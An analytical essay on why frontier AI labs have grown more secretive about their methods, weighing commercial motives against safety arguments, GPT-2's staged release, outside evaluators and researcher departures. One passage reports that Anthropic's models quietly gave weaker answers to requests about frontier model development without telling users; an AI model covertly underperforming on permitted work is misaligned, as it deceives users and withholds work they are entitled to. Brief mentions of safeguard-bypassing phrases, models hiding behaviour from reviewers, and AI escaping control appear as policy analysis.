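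John Ioannidis's study of highly valued AI companies also shows how few of their people write papers. In 2025 the companies led about one in a thousand AI papers. OpenAI alone received almost 40% of the citations to the companies' work, yet Xu reports that only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks the important question is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its work and build on it. He thinks it matters little whether the company publishes in a journal or on a blog.

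By that standard, open models have become less open too. In 2022, more than 79% of downloads were of models whose developers had disclosed their training data, but by 2025 the figure was 39%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Because these are shares of downloads, part of the fall may come from people switching to models whose developers had never disclosed their data.

### What frontier labs still publish

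When a frontier lab releases a model in 2026, it usually publishes a model card, often called a system card, with test results, known dangers and safeguards. These cards can help customers decide whether to use a model and help outsiders judge its risks, but they rarely help anyone build one. They generally leave out the parameter count, the architecture, the sources and proportions of the training data, and the computing power and settings used in training. They also leave out most of the failed experiments, and knowing about those could save a rival a good deal of money.

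Some model cards also include little about safety. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a preview and published a six-page model card three weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers complained that the card had no substantive detail about outside testing and accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit. Google also refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

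Frontier labs also publish research on safety and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. OpenAI runs a blog for alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) that is too early or too narrow for a full paper. *Hello World*, the opening post, compares the blog to a lab notebook and says its aim is to share work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. OpenAI shares this work while withholding the methods it uses to train its best models.

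The decision rule gives a commercial reason for the difference. A safety finding seldom brings in customers by itself, so a month's lead in safety is usually worth little. A company may also gain when rivals adopt its finding, because an accident at one laboratory could damage trust in all of them. But laboratories may also publish safety research to prevent harm, and either motive would lead to much the same behavior.

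The labs publish scientific results for similar reasons. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News, and Google makes far more money from advertising than from protein predictions. Google's review of its 2024 research describes the error rates of its quantum processors in some detail. Google Research presents this work as a step toward solving problems in fusion and drug discovery, so a lead in quantum computing may be worth little now and a great deal later. Language models were in that position in 2017. On this view, Google will publish less about quantum computers if they become profitable.

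The labs' secrecy about methods is also why they try to control what outside evaluators publish, the subject of Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Detailed tests can reveal something about how a developer trained a model, so a company has more reason to restrict safety reports as well when its methods become more valuable.

### A forecast from 2022

In 2022 a researcher who had studied how other developers caught up with GPT-3 predicted that the leading companies would become more secretive. The researcher gave a 70% chance that, in every year from 2023 until AI transformed the world, the top three language model developers would be more closed on average than they were in 2022. In 2022 the top three were Google, DeepMind and OpenAI.

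The prediction went against much of what the researcher had found about papers. The developers of nine models similar to GPT-3 had almost always published the architecture and training settings, though five had kept their training code private. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, based its own model's settings on GPT-3's because it couldn't afford to search for better ones. The researcher estimated that published settings saved an imitator about 8% of its computing costs, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. For a model like GPT-3, that came to about $440,000. For a $100 million training run, 8% would be $8 million, so the details companies used to publish have become more valuable as models have grown.

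So far the forecast has been right about methods. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, Google said little about Gemini's design in 2024, DeepMind's embargo became public in 2025, and companies were still keeping research private in 2026. Weights are only a partial exception, because OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 but it was weaker than the company's best model.

The result only mildly supports this view. The researcher expected companies to protect their technical lead and intellectual property, avoid attracting regulators, and worry about misuse. All four motives would lead to more secrecy, so the forecast could come true whichever one mattered most. The details of what companies withheld are more informative. For example, commercial value explains why ServiceNow would publish less about business software, but fear of misuse doesn't.

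The researcher also gave a 70% chance that, for at least five years, some developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread the technology. This prediction has held so far. DeepSeek has released capable models, and so has Meta, though less consistently. Secrecy at the top three companies therefore doesn't stop methods and models from spreading through other developers.

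### Companies with large revenues that still publish

Google, Meta and Nvidia are among the richest companies and still publish many papers, which is odd if companies stop publishing when AI becomes profitable. Socher even told Hemmadi that publishing papers makes sense for a start-up only once it is earning a profit. Many of the highly valued start-ups in Ioannidis's study had never led a paper, so on the whole poorer companies don't seem to publish more.

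This is a good objection to the idea that revenue alone makes a company secretive. But the decision rule depends on how much a lead in a particular method is worth, which is hard to judge from a company's total revenue. Google can earn billions from advertising and still lose almost nothing by publishing a paper on proteins. A start-up with no revenue may depend entirely on one method, and may also have no staff to spare for writing papers.

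Nvidia published the code for training Megatron, a large language model, but not the model's weights. The code helped people train models on Nvidia's chips, so it increased demand for the chips. Releasing the weights would have saved some of those people from having to train a model, and Nvidia might have sold fewer chips.

ServiceNow similarly divides its 55-person research group between work for publication and for its products. Nicolas Chapados, the group's head, said its research helps convince customers and job candidates that the company is serious about AI. Cohere's research arm released a model that works in 101 languages, along with its training data, and used what it had learned to improve the company's paid model in Arabic, Korean and Chinese. But Cohere held back its proprietary data and some of the techniques that improved its models' performance, for business and safety reasons.

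Google's work on efficiency is harder to explain. Google Research says its techniques for making language models answer faster are used across Google's products and throughout the industry. These techniques lower the cost of every answer, so they are plainly worth money to a company that serves billions of people, and they save Google's competitors money too.

Some of this work is older than the change in policy. Google researchers described speculative decoding in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. In this technique, a small model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks them together, which is faster than having the large model write each word in turn. Other laboratories had strong reasons to look for similar shortcuts, so Google might not have been able to keep the idea to itself for long. A paper explaining, without delay, how Google trained its best current Gemini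 model would be much stronger evidence against this view.

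## Safety reasons for withholding, and the replies

The decision rule for publishing counts only a company's own gains and losses, but a published method can also harm people outside the company. Those who want labs to publish less worry mainly that someone might use a published result to attack others, and that publication might speed up the race between labs and leave them less time to make powerful models safe. The second worry applies even if everyone who reads the paper means well.

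### How openness can tighten a race

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness could intensify the race to develop AI. By openness he mostly meant releasing code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A developer with only a small lead risks losing it by stopping.

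Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test once the rest of an AI system works. A laboratory with a one-year lead could do that work and still finish first. If publication had cut its lead to two months, doing the work would put it four months behind, and a less careful laboratory might win. The same problem arises if safety makes a system perform worse, for example if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more developers near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

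Bostrom didn't conclude that laboratories should stop publishing at once. If dangerous AI was still far off, ideas published in 2017 would have spread widely before the final stage anyway, so a laboratory could start open and close later. Ilya Sutskever had suggested a similar plan to OpenAI's other founders in January 2016. Bostrom saw a drawback. Many people favor openness because they hope it will stop one group from monopolizing AI, but a company that can close whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to sharing anything.

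OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it was still publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It also feared a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with a careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

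### GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on this part of the Charter in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a coherent page of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such a model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model and a paper on the method, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

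OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 from the paper. It hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Between releases, outside partners studied how people might misuse GPT-2.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding was futile. But Hugging Face followed OpenAI's example and held back a large model of its own, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington.

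When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though one partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. In August it had estimated that a useful detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

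In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 a "misplaced worry". He credits that fear with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing gradually stronger models so that society can adjust to each one. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, though nobody knew that for certain in February 2019.

The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's motives than about whether withholding works. In February 2019 OpenAI was still a nonprofit and had no model to sell, so it wouldn't have lost customers by releasing the weights. It can't have withheld them to protect revenue, though it may have wanted publicity, as critics suspected.

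### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic separates capability research, which makes models more powerful or cheaper to train, from safety research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company generally didn't publish capability research because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. The company did publish safety research, which it thought would help the rest of the field.

The company also said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of launching it. That probably hurt Anthropic's business, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and won most of the early users. The delay therefore makes Anthropic's stated reason more believable. But Albergotti reported that in early 2024 Anthropic gave competition as its reason for holding back capability findings. It may well have had both reasons all along.

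Safety research and capability research are also hard to separate. Training a model on people's judgments of its answers began largely as safety research, and it became one of the methods that made ChatGPT useful. A company that discovered a similar method today could publish it as safety research or withhold it as capability research.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe address deliberate misuse but not racing. They start from the premise that a paper can help both attackers and defenders, and ask which group it helps more.

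Attackers gain from a publication only if they can use it and couldn't have got the knowledge some other way. The most capable attackers might have discovered the knowledge themselves, and the least capable can't do anything with it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". How much defenders gain depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

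Suppose 100 groups want to exploit a weakness, and each would do $1 million of damage. Ten could find the weakness themselves, 60 couldn't use it even with instructions, and 30 could use it only if someone published it. Without publication, the damage is $10 million. With publication, 40 groups can attack, but defenders also learn what to fix. If the fix stops 95% of the damage, $2 million remains and publication was a good idea. If it stops only 20%, the damage rises to $32 million. The numbers are invented, but in general publication reduces the damage when

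d > G / (G + I)

d is the share of damage the fix prevents, G is the number of attackers in the Goldilocks zone, and I is the number who would have found the weakness anyway. In the example, the fix has to prevent more than 75% of the damage. The formula assumes that defenders would do nothing without the publication. If they would have done something anyway, the fix has to prevent an even larger share.

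Software bugs usually pass this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, it removes the problem completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a bug themselves, so security researchers normally warn the software's maker and then publish. Several critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 borrowed their arguments from this practice.

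Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse is often harder to fix because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognize one another by voice, and no software patch can change that. A company could try to detect artificial voices, but it might have to monitor its employees' calls and would sometimes flag real voices. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The Allen Institute and University of Washington team found that when it used its detector to filter its model's fake articles, those that remained were harder to catch.

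They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so publishing a paper could make misuse worse and still be worthwhile.

Publishing a new training method mainly helps organizations that can afford to train a large model but wouldn't have found the method themselves. These include rival laboratories and some governments, but hardly any ordinary criminals. Defenders don't gain much either, because knowing how a model was trained seldom helps detect its output. The greater danger, which Bostrom describes, is that publication may bring rivals closer to the leading laboratories.

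Publishing a model's weights helps many more attackers, because they no longer have to pay for training and can remove the model's safeguards. Defenders benefit too, and OpenAI cited better detection as a reason for releasing the full GPT-2. But a developer can give defenders most of that benefit without publishing the weights, as OpenAI did when it shared the larger models privately with partners.

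Whether to withhold a newly found flaw depends on how quickly someone can fix it. If a researcher finds a phrase that makes a closed model ignore its safeguards, the company can block it for every user, so the researcher should tell the company first and publish afterwards. But nobody can force people who have downloaded a model's weights to install a fix. Some flaws outside AI are just as hard to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in every affected building.

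### Rivals, outside checks and concentrated power

GPT-2 also illustrates the most common reply to these arguments, that rivals will catch up anyway. Zuckerberg made a version of this reply when he said other countries could easily steal American weights. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that if every researcher reasons this way, everyone publishes. They think researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. That is a good argument for a shared rule, but less persuasive to a laboratory whose rivals would ignore the rule.

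A delay can still be useful if someone uses the time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too good at finding ways into computer systems for a general release. It published a 244-page system card but gave access only to selected technology partners, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models eventually and wanted defenders to protect their systems before then.

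Another reply is that outsiders can't check work that labs don't publish. Bostrom takes this seriously because he thinks people can deceive themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities. A model that can't do a task fails visibly, but an unsafe model may seem safe for a long time. Outside criticism may therefore improve safety work more than capability work. LeCun has said something similar about research in general.

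Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that its models might pose when they automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed it in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found that the assessment didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

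METR could make this criticism because Anthropic had disclosed its reasoning, which didn't require publishing a training method. The need for outside checks is therefore a stronger argument for publishing evidence about risks, and for giving reviewers access to models, than for publishing methods. Bostrom also recommends this kind of partial openness. Reviewers sometimes need to know how a model was trained, for instance to judge whether training could have taught it to hide what it is doing. A company can tell them in confidence, but then the public has to trust the reviewers, and the reviewers have to be free to report what they find.

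People also worry that secrecy concentrates power. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and that many people had good reason to fear such concentration. Zuckerberg made this concern the main theme of his August 2026 essay. Altman also warns against a handful of companies controlling superintelligence, but he proposes giving everyone access to capable AI rather than publishing how OpenAI builds it.

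Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely. But if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence goes largely to those who are already rich or powerful. He also worries about what happens if many independent groups have advanced AI and attacking becomes much easier than defending. For example, if a cheap engineered microbe could devastate the natural environment, only one of those groups would need to release it.

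### A model in which full publication ends the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that if every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none would have a reason to race. This seems to contradict Bostrom's conclusion.

The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A lab that gets through the period sooner receives its earnings sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize. But faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make AI systems safe, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

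Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Laboratories slow down until V falls to a threshold. If they keep their findings private, the threshold is

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, or the cost of waiting a month for earnings, π is the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ measures how much finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning. The discount rate is multiplied by N because a catastrophe would hurt all N laboratories, but each considers only its own loss. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A laboratory will therefore refuse another month of delay even if it would cut the hazard by 5 percentage points.

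Full publication removes both causes of racing. All the laboratories have the same findings and finish together, so each has a one-in-three chance of the prize whatever it does, and the 7.5% disappears. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone equally, so for the same added risk, a laboratory brings its own finish forward by only a third as much as before, which reduces 3r to r. The threshold falls to 0.25%, the same as under a rule that set one pace for the whole industry.

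| | Threshold for V | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings, prize favors speed | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, prize ignores speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Full and immediate publication | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so both figures are assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, slowing to the coordinated pace cuts it to about 4%.

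The result also depends on several simplifications. Each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it, always spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and ignores what it earns from customers along the way. The danger ends when the period ends. The result also requires that delay make the world safer, which is true in the model only because safety researchers keep learning in the meantime. Gan is concerned with AI escaping human control, so the model leaves out criminals who might read the published papers.

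The result no longer holds under partial publication, because a laboratory can get ahead again. With Gan's figures, a six-month head start, the length of DeepMind's reported embargo, raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize against two level rivals from 33% to 44%. Even without an embargo, rivals need time to turn a paper into a working model. A laboratory that publishes most of its findings but keeps the best ones private has an even greater advantage, since it can use everyone else's work as well as its own. Gan also points out that foreign rivals, which the model doesn't include, could read the papers.

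Bostrom and Gan can both be right. Bostrom considers a world with somewhat more openness, where laboratories are closer together but can still pull ahead, while Gan considers one with complete openness, where they can't. A little more publication might therefore make racing worse even if complete publication would end it. No company can move from partial to complete openness by itself, because a company that publishes alone gives its findings to rivals and gets nothing back.

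### Safety or competition

If safety were the main reason for secrecy, companies would withhold dangerous results that had no commercial value and publish valuable ones that were harmless. They would do the opposite if the main reason were competition.

| | If safety decides | If competition decides | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's full weights, 2019 | Withhold | Release | OpenAI withheld them for nearly nine months |
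| Methods for training the best models | Withhold | Withhold | Mostly withheld them |
| Safety research with little commercial value | Publish | Publish | Published much of it |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Let evaluators publish, except for dangerous details | Control what they publish | OpenAI and Anthropic sought control |
| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | Withhold the details | Little reason to withhold | OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the details |

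The dispute over outside reviewers is the best evidence that competition is a reason for withholding. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company should let outside reviewers publish their main conclusions unedited, and OpenAI soon took a similar position. Yet two people who knew about the talks told Reuters that, until at least October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish. Stan reports that the companies were worried about trade secrets, and especially that reviewers working inside one laboratory might take what they learned to another. One idea was to ban reviewers from working at two laboratories at once.

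Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and reviewers may say when it has made large cuts. Readers then know that something is missing, but not whether it was a training method, a recipe for a weapon or an embarrassing result.

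The cryptography case points more toward safety. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and didn't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

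The companies obtained these findings with AI, and the weaknesses are in mathematics that other people rely on. Withholding them is therefore a different decision from withholding a way to train a model. It is also easy to justify by Shevlane and Dafoe's test. Organizations can protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, by moving to newer cryptographic standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. But the move is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves expect to finish it only in the first half of 2027, after bringing their plans forward by several years. Until then, publishing the details would help attackers much more than defenders.

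Anthropic did publish some less dangerous results. On November 30 it released four papers on the mathematics behind some of the newer standards, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they were an important theoretical advance but no practical threat to the standards in use, according to 字母榜's *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026) ("Can OpenAI and Anthropic together stop the AI 'gray rhino'?"). Within a week of publishing them, Anthropic also confirmed that it was withholding other findings that someone might easily use in an attack.

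Competition could still explain some of what the two companies left out. A rival, for example, might use the date of a discovery to infer how capable an unreleased model was at the time. An attacker might also use it to guess how hard the weakness is to find. And since the companies were consulting the government about disclosure, they may not have felt free to publish.

The companies have also disclosed information that competition alone would have led them to keep secret. In late November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of pre-training loss across the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so the chart gives rivals some idea of OpenAI's progress. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published similar curves for Claude on December 4. 字母榜 reports that both men were arguing for common limits on how fast AI improves. But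 the curves don't explain how to train a better model, so neither company gave up a method.

Commercial and safety motives usually lead to the same decision about publishing the methods themselves, because a large gain in capability makes a technique both valuable and dangerous. Companies often give both reasons, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, and outsiders can't examine a secret method to judge which reason fits it better.

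The same difficulty arises when companies restrict how people use their models. In June 2026 users discovered that Anthropic's newest models detected requests for help developing frontier language models and gave less effective answers without any notice to the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog. Such a limit might slow dangerous research, but it would also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

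Bostrom's argument makes it even harder to separate safety motives from commercial ones. If a laboratory needs a lead to be careful, then anything that protects its lead, including ordinary commercial secrecy, also protects safety. A company could use this reasoning to justify withholding almost any method. Shaya Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, wrote in November 2026 that the company's pursuit of a lead for the sake of safety had made the race worse.

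But a lead helps safety only if the company is willing to give up some of it, and outsiders can sometimes see whether it does. 字母榜 reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, and planned to move more than 100 technical staff to safety work. If a month's lead is worth $100 million, a six-week delay costs about $150 million. A company that cared only about competition wouldn't choose to pay that, though it might claim safety as the reason for a delay it needed for technical reasons.

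## Whether researchers can still make a company publish

Apple began publishing in 2016 because its secrecy was driving good candidates away. The frontier labs have since become more secretive while competing even harder for staff, so we can now check whether researchers can still make a company publish.

If researchers value permission to publish as part of their compensation, a laboratory that withdraws it has in effect cut that compensation. It should lose staff to laboratories that still allow publication, especially the researchers who care most about publishing. But if money and access to computing power can replace publication, researchers should go wherever those are best, whatever the rules on papers, and a secretive laboratory that offers both should keep its staff.

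Researchers also leave for reasons unrelated to publishing, so the predictions differ more about where people go than about how many leave. Other laboratories' rules matter too, because someone who resigns over a publishing ban gains nothing by joining a company with the same ban. If all the leading laboratories restrict papers, they may not lose researchers to one another over it.

### DeepMind's departures

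Google DeepMind restricted papers on generative AI and then lost many well-known researchers. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks AI talent, used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reported its findings in Fortune in August 2026. DeepMind hired about 12 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Zeki recorded no steeper drop for a major laboratory in any region.

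Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with DeepMind's stricter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

Both figures could have fallen without any increase in unhappiness. The ratio would drop from 12 to 2 if six times as many people left, or if the company hired a sixth as many. DeepMind's share of European hires would have fallen just as far if its own hiring had stayed constant while total hiring grew to 2.6 times its old level. Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted the transferred staff as arrivals, the starting ratio is too high.

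The timing is also hard to interpret. Sifted, a news site covering European start-ups, reported that former employees were already giving DeepMind's turn toward products as a reason to leave around the time of the 2023 merger. DeepMind's embargo became public in April 2025, two months after Google angered many of its engineers by dropping a promise not to build AI for weapons. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that some employees have to wait up to a year before they can join a competitor. A researcher who resigned over the embargo in April 2025 might not have appeared at Anthropic until spring 2026.

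Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures: cash offers from rivals, frustration at falling behind, low morale, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. In an earlier article, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates and that one engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Nolan also reported that more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against a contract with the Pentagon, and that Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over it.

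Many researchers also couldn't get enough computing power. Google sells its AI chips to outside customers, including Anthropic, while its researchers compete for what is left. Google allocates the chips years in advance but sometimes changes its priorities with little notice, according to CNBC reporting cited in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*.

The publication rules are especially hard to separate from the turn to products, because Google adopted both to compete with OpenAI. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Someone who left for that reason may have missed publishing but missed choosing a research topic even more.

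Zeki's figures by field offer a slightly better test. Of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, 19.2% specialized in language models or systems that combine text with other media, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo applied to generative AI, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if it drove people away. But the difference is under four percentage points, and rivals also wanted language-model researchers most.

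A count of departures can easily mislead. The AlphaFold 2 paper has 29 named authors, and 13 have left DeepMind since it came out in 2021. That is about 11% a year, which isn't obviously an exodus. According to the Financial Times, DeepMind had also moved most of the authors to other projects in the year before July 2026.

### Where they went

In the year before Zeki's analysis, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to three companies that also restrict papers on their best methods. This is the best evidence against the idea that people left in order to publish.

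| | Arrivals per departure | Share of DeepMind's leavers | Publishing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 25% | Generally doesn't publish capability research |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 14% | Discloses little about how it trains its best models |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 21% | Added a stricter review at FAIR in 2025 |
| DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | | Delays some generative AI papers and may refuse others |

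Meta's rules may be less strict than they seem. Huang and Weinberg report in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that some members of FAIR resented the extra review. But heise online's *FAIR* reports that a company spokesperson said Meta had not prevented researchers from publishing.

Anthropic is the hardest lab to reconcile with the view that secrecy drives researchers away, because it has the strictest stated policy on capability research and by far the highest ratio of arrivals to departures. Its ratio is high partly because it is growing quickly. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, against 27% at DeepMind. At Anthropic's rate, with 22 arrivals per departure, a group of 100 people would gain about 159 in a year and lose about 7. If the group still lost 7 but grew by only 27%, it would gain 34, and the ratio would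 be about 5 to 1. This calculation is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. It suggests that growth explains most of the gap between Anthropic and DeepMind, though Anthropic still seems to keep its people better.

However, Anthropic could hardly have grown so fast if good researchers generally refused to work under its policy. People were already moving there before the embargo could have had much effect. Fortune (2025) reported in June, two months after the embargo became public, that almost 11 engineers went from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. The figure came from the venture capital firm SignalFire.

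Anthropic lets its staff publish a good deal, as long as the work counts as safety research. That includes what it calls "alignment capabilities", methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless, which Anthropic says are often economically valuable too. A DeepMind researcher who studies how neural networks work internally could therefore join Anthropic and keep publishing. Anthropic's recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that all the company's papers have engineers among their authors, and also advertises its mission, salaries and equity.

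The figures show that a company can recruit very well while keeping its most valuable methods secret, at least if it lets people publish on other subjects. Researchers may still care about publishing, and the 40% who went somewhere other than these three companies may include people who cared more about openness.

### The pay offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta offered AI researchers more than most companies pay their chief executives. Matt Deitke, 24, received $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first year, according to New York Times reporting cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). The Wall Street Journal reported that an offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion. Bloomberg reported that Meta's contract with the former head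 of Apple's AI models team was worth $200 million over several years.

Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg said that many of the numbers in reports about his offers were inaccurate, but he acknowledged "an absolute premium" for the best people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025).

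Those were the extremes. A Reuters story in Gulf Times reported that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that DeepMind had offered some people $20 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* put top pay at about $500,000 in 2017, when Google published the transformer.

How these sums compare with the value of publishing depends on whether that value rises with pay. If the pay gap of 13% to 28% between academic and industrial scientists is still a fair guide, a lab that let a $10 million researcher publish could pay them $1.3 million to $2.8 million less. With 100 such researchers, it would save $130 million to $280 million a year. That is more than the $120 million the frontier lab in the earlier example expected to lose by publishing a valuable training method, so hiring would still be a strong reason to publish.

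But the percentage probably doesn't carry over to much larger salaries. Someone who would give up $39,000 of a $300,000 salary to publish wouldn't necessarily give up $1.3 million of a $10 million one. If publishing is worth a fixed $39,000 to $84,000 a year, Deitke's reported $62.5 million a year is roughly 700 to 1,600 times as much. Meta tightened the publishing rules at FAIR within months of making the offers, which suggests it thought it could cheaply compensate researchers for losing the right to publish. Its managers may also have thought that FAIR's scientists and the new recruits wanted different things.

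Researchers who could earn the most in industry now give up more money by staying in a university, where they can publish freely. *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (Education Research Report, 2026) describes a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. The top 1% of industry scientists who publish now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. Some excellent researchers still refuse industry offers, but they give up much more pay than Stern's biologists did.

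Researchers who expect short careers also have a reason to prefer cash to papers. Some worry that they will lose their bargaining power as AI automates more of the work of improving models, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). If they are right, a reputation built on papers is worth less because they will have fewer years to benefit from it.

### Computing power and reputation

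Besides money, companies can offer researchers resources for their work as a substitute for publication. Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that when he looked for a job in 2023, OpenAI's offer was "financially not the best option". He chose it because the company would put people and computing power behind the work he wanted to do. Zuckerberg has said that having the most computing power per researcher helps Meta attract the best people.

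Meta reportedly promised some recruits tens of thousands of chips (Storyboard18, *Meta's $250 million offer for 24-year-old AI researcher*, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used for Olmo 3, running 10,000 chips for a year costs about $175 million, nearly three times Deitke's reported annual pay. The chips aren't part of the researcher's pay, but someone with an idea about training large models can't test it properly without them, and a university that would let the person publish can't supply them.

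Researchers also depend less on papers to make their names. LeCun thought in 2016 that secrecy ruined careers, but seven of the first 11 recruits Alexandr Wang listed for Meta's superintelligence team had worked at OpenAI, which had said little about its best methods for more than two years. People involved in recruiting told Reuters that there are between a few dozen and about a thousand elite AI researchers. In a group that small, former colleagues know who did what, and working on a famous model can build a researcher's reputation as a famous paper used to.

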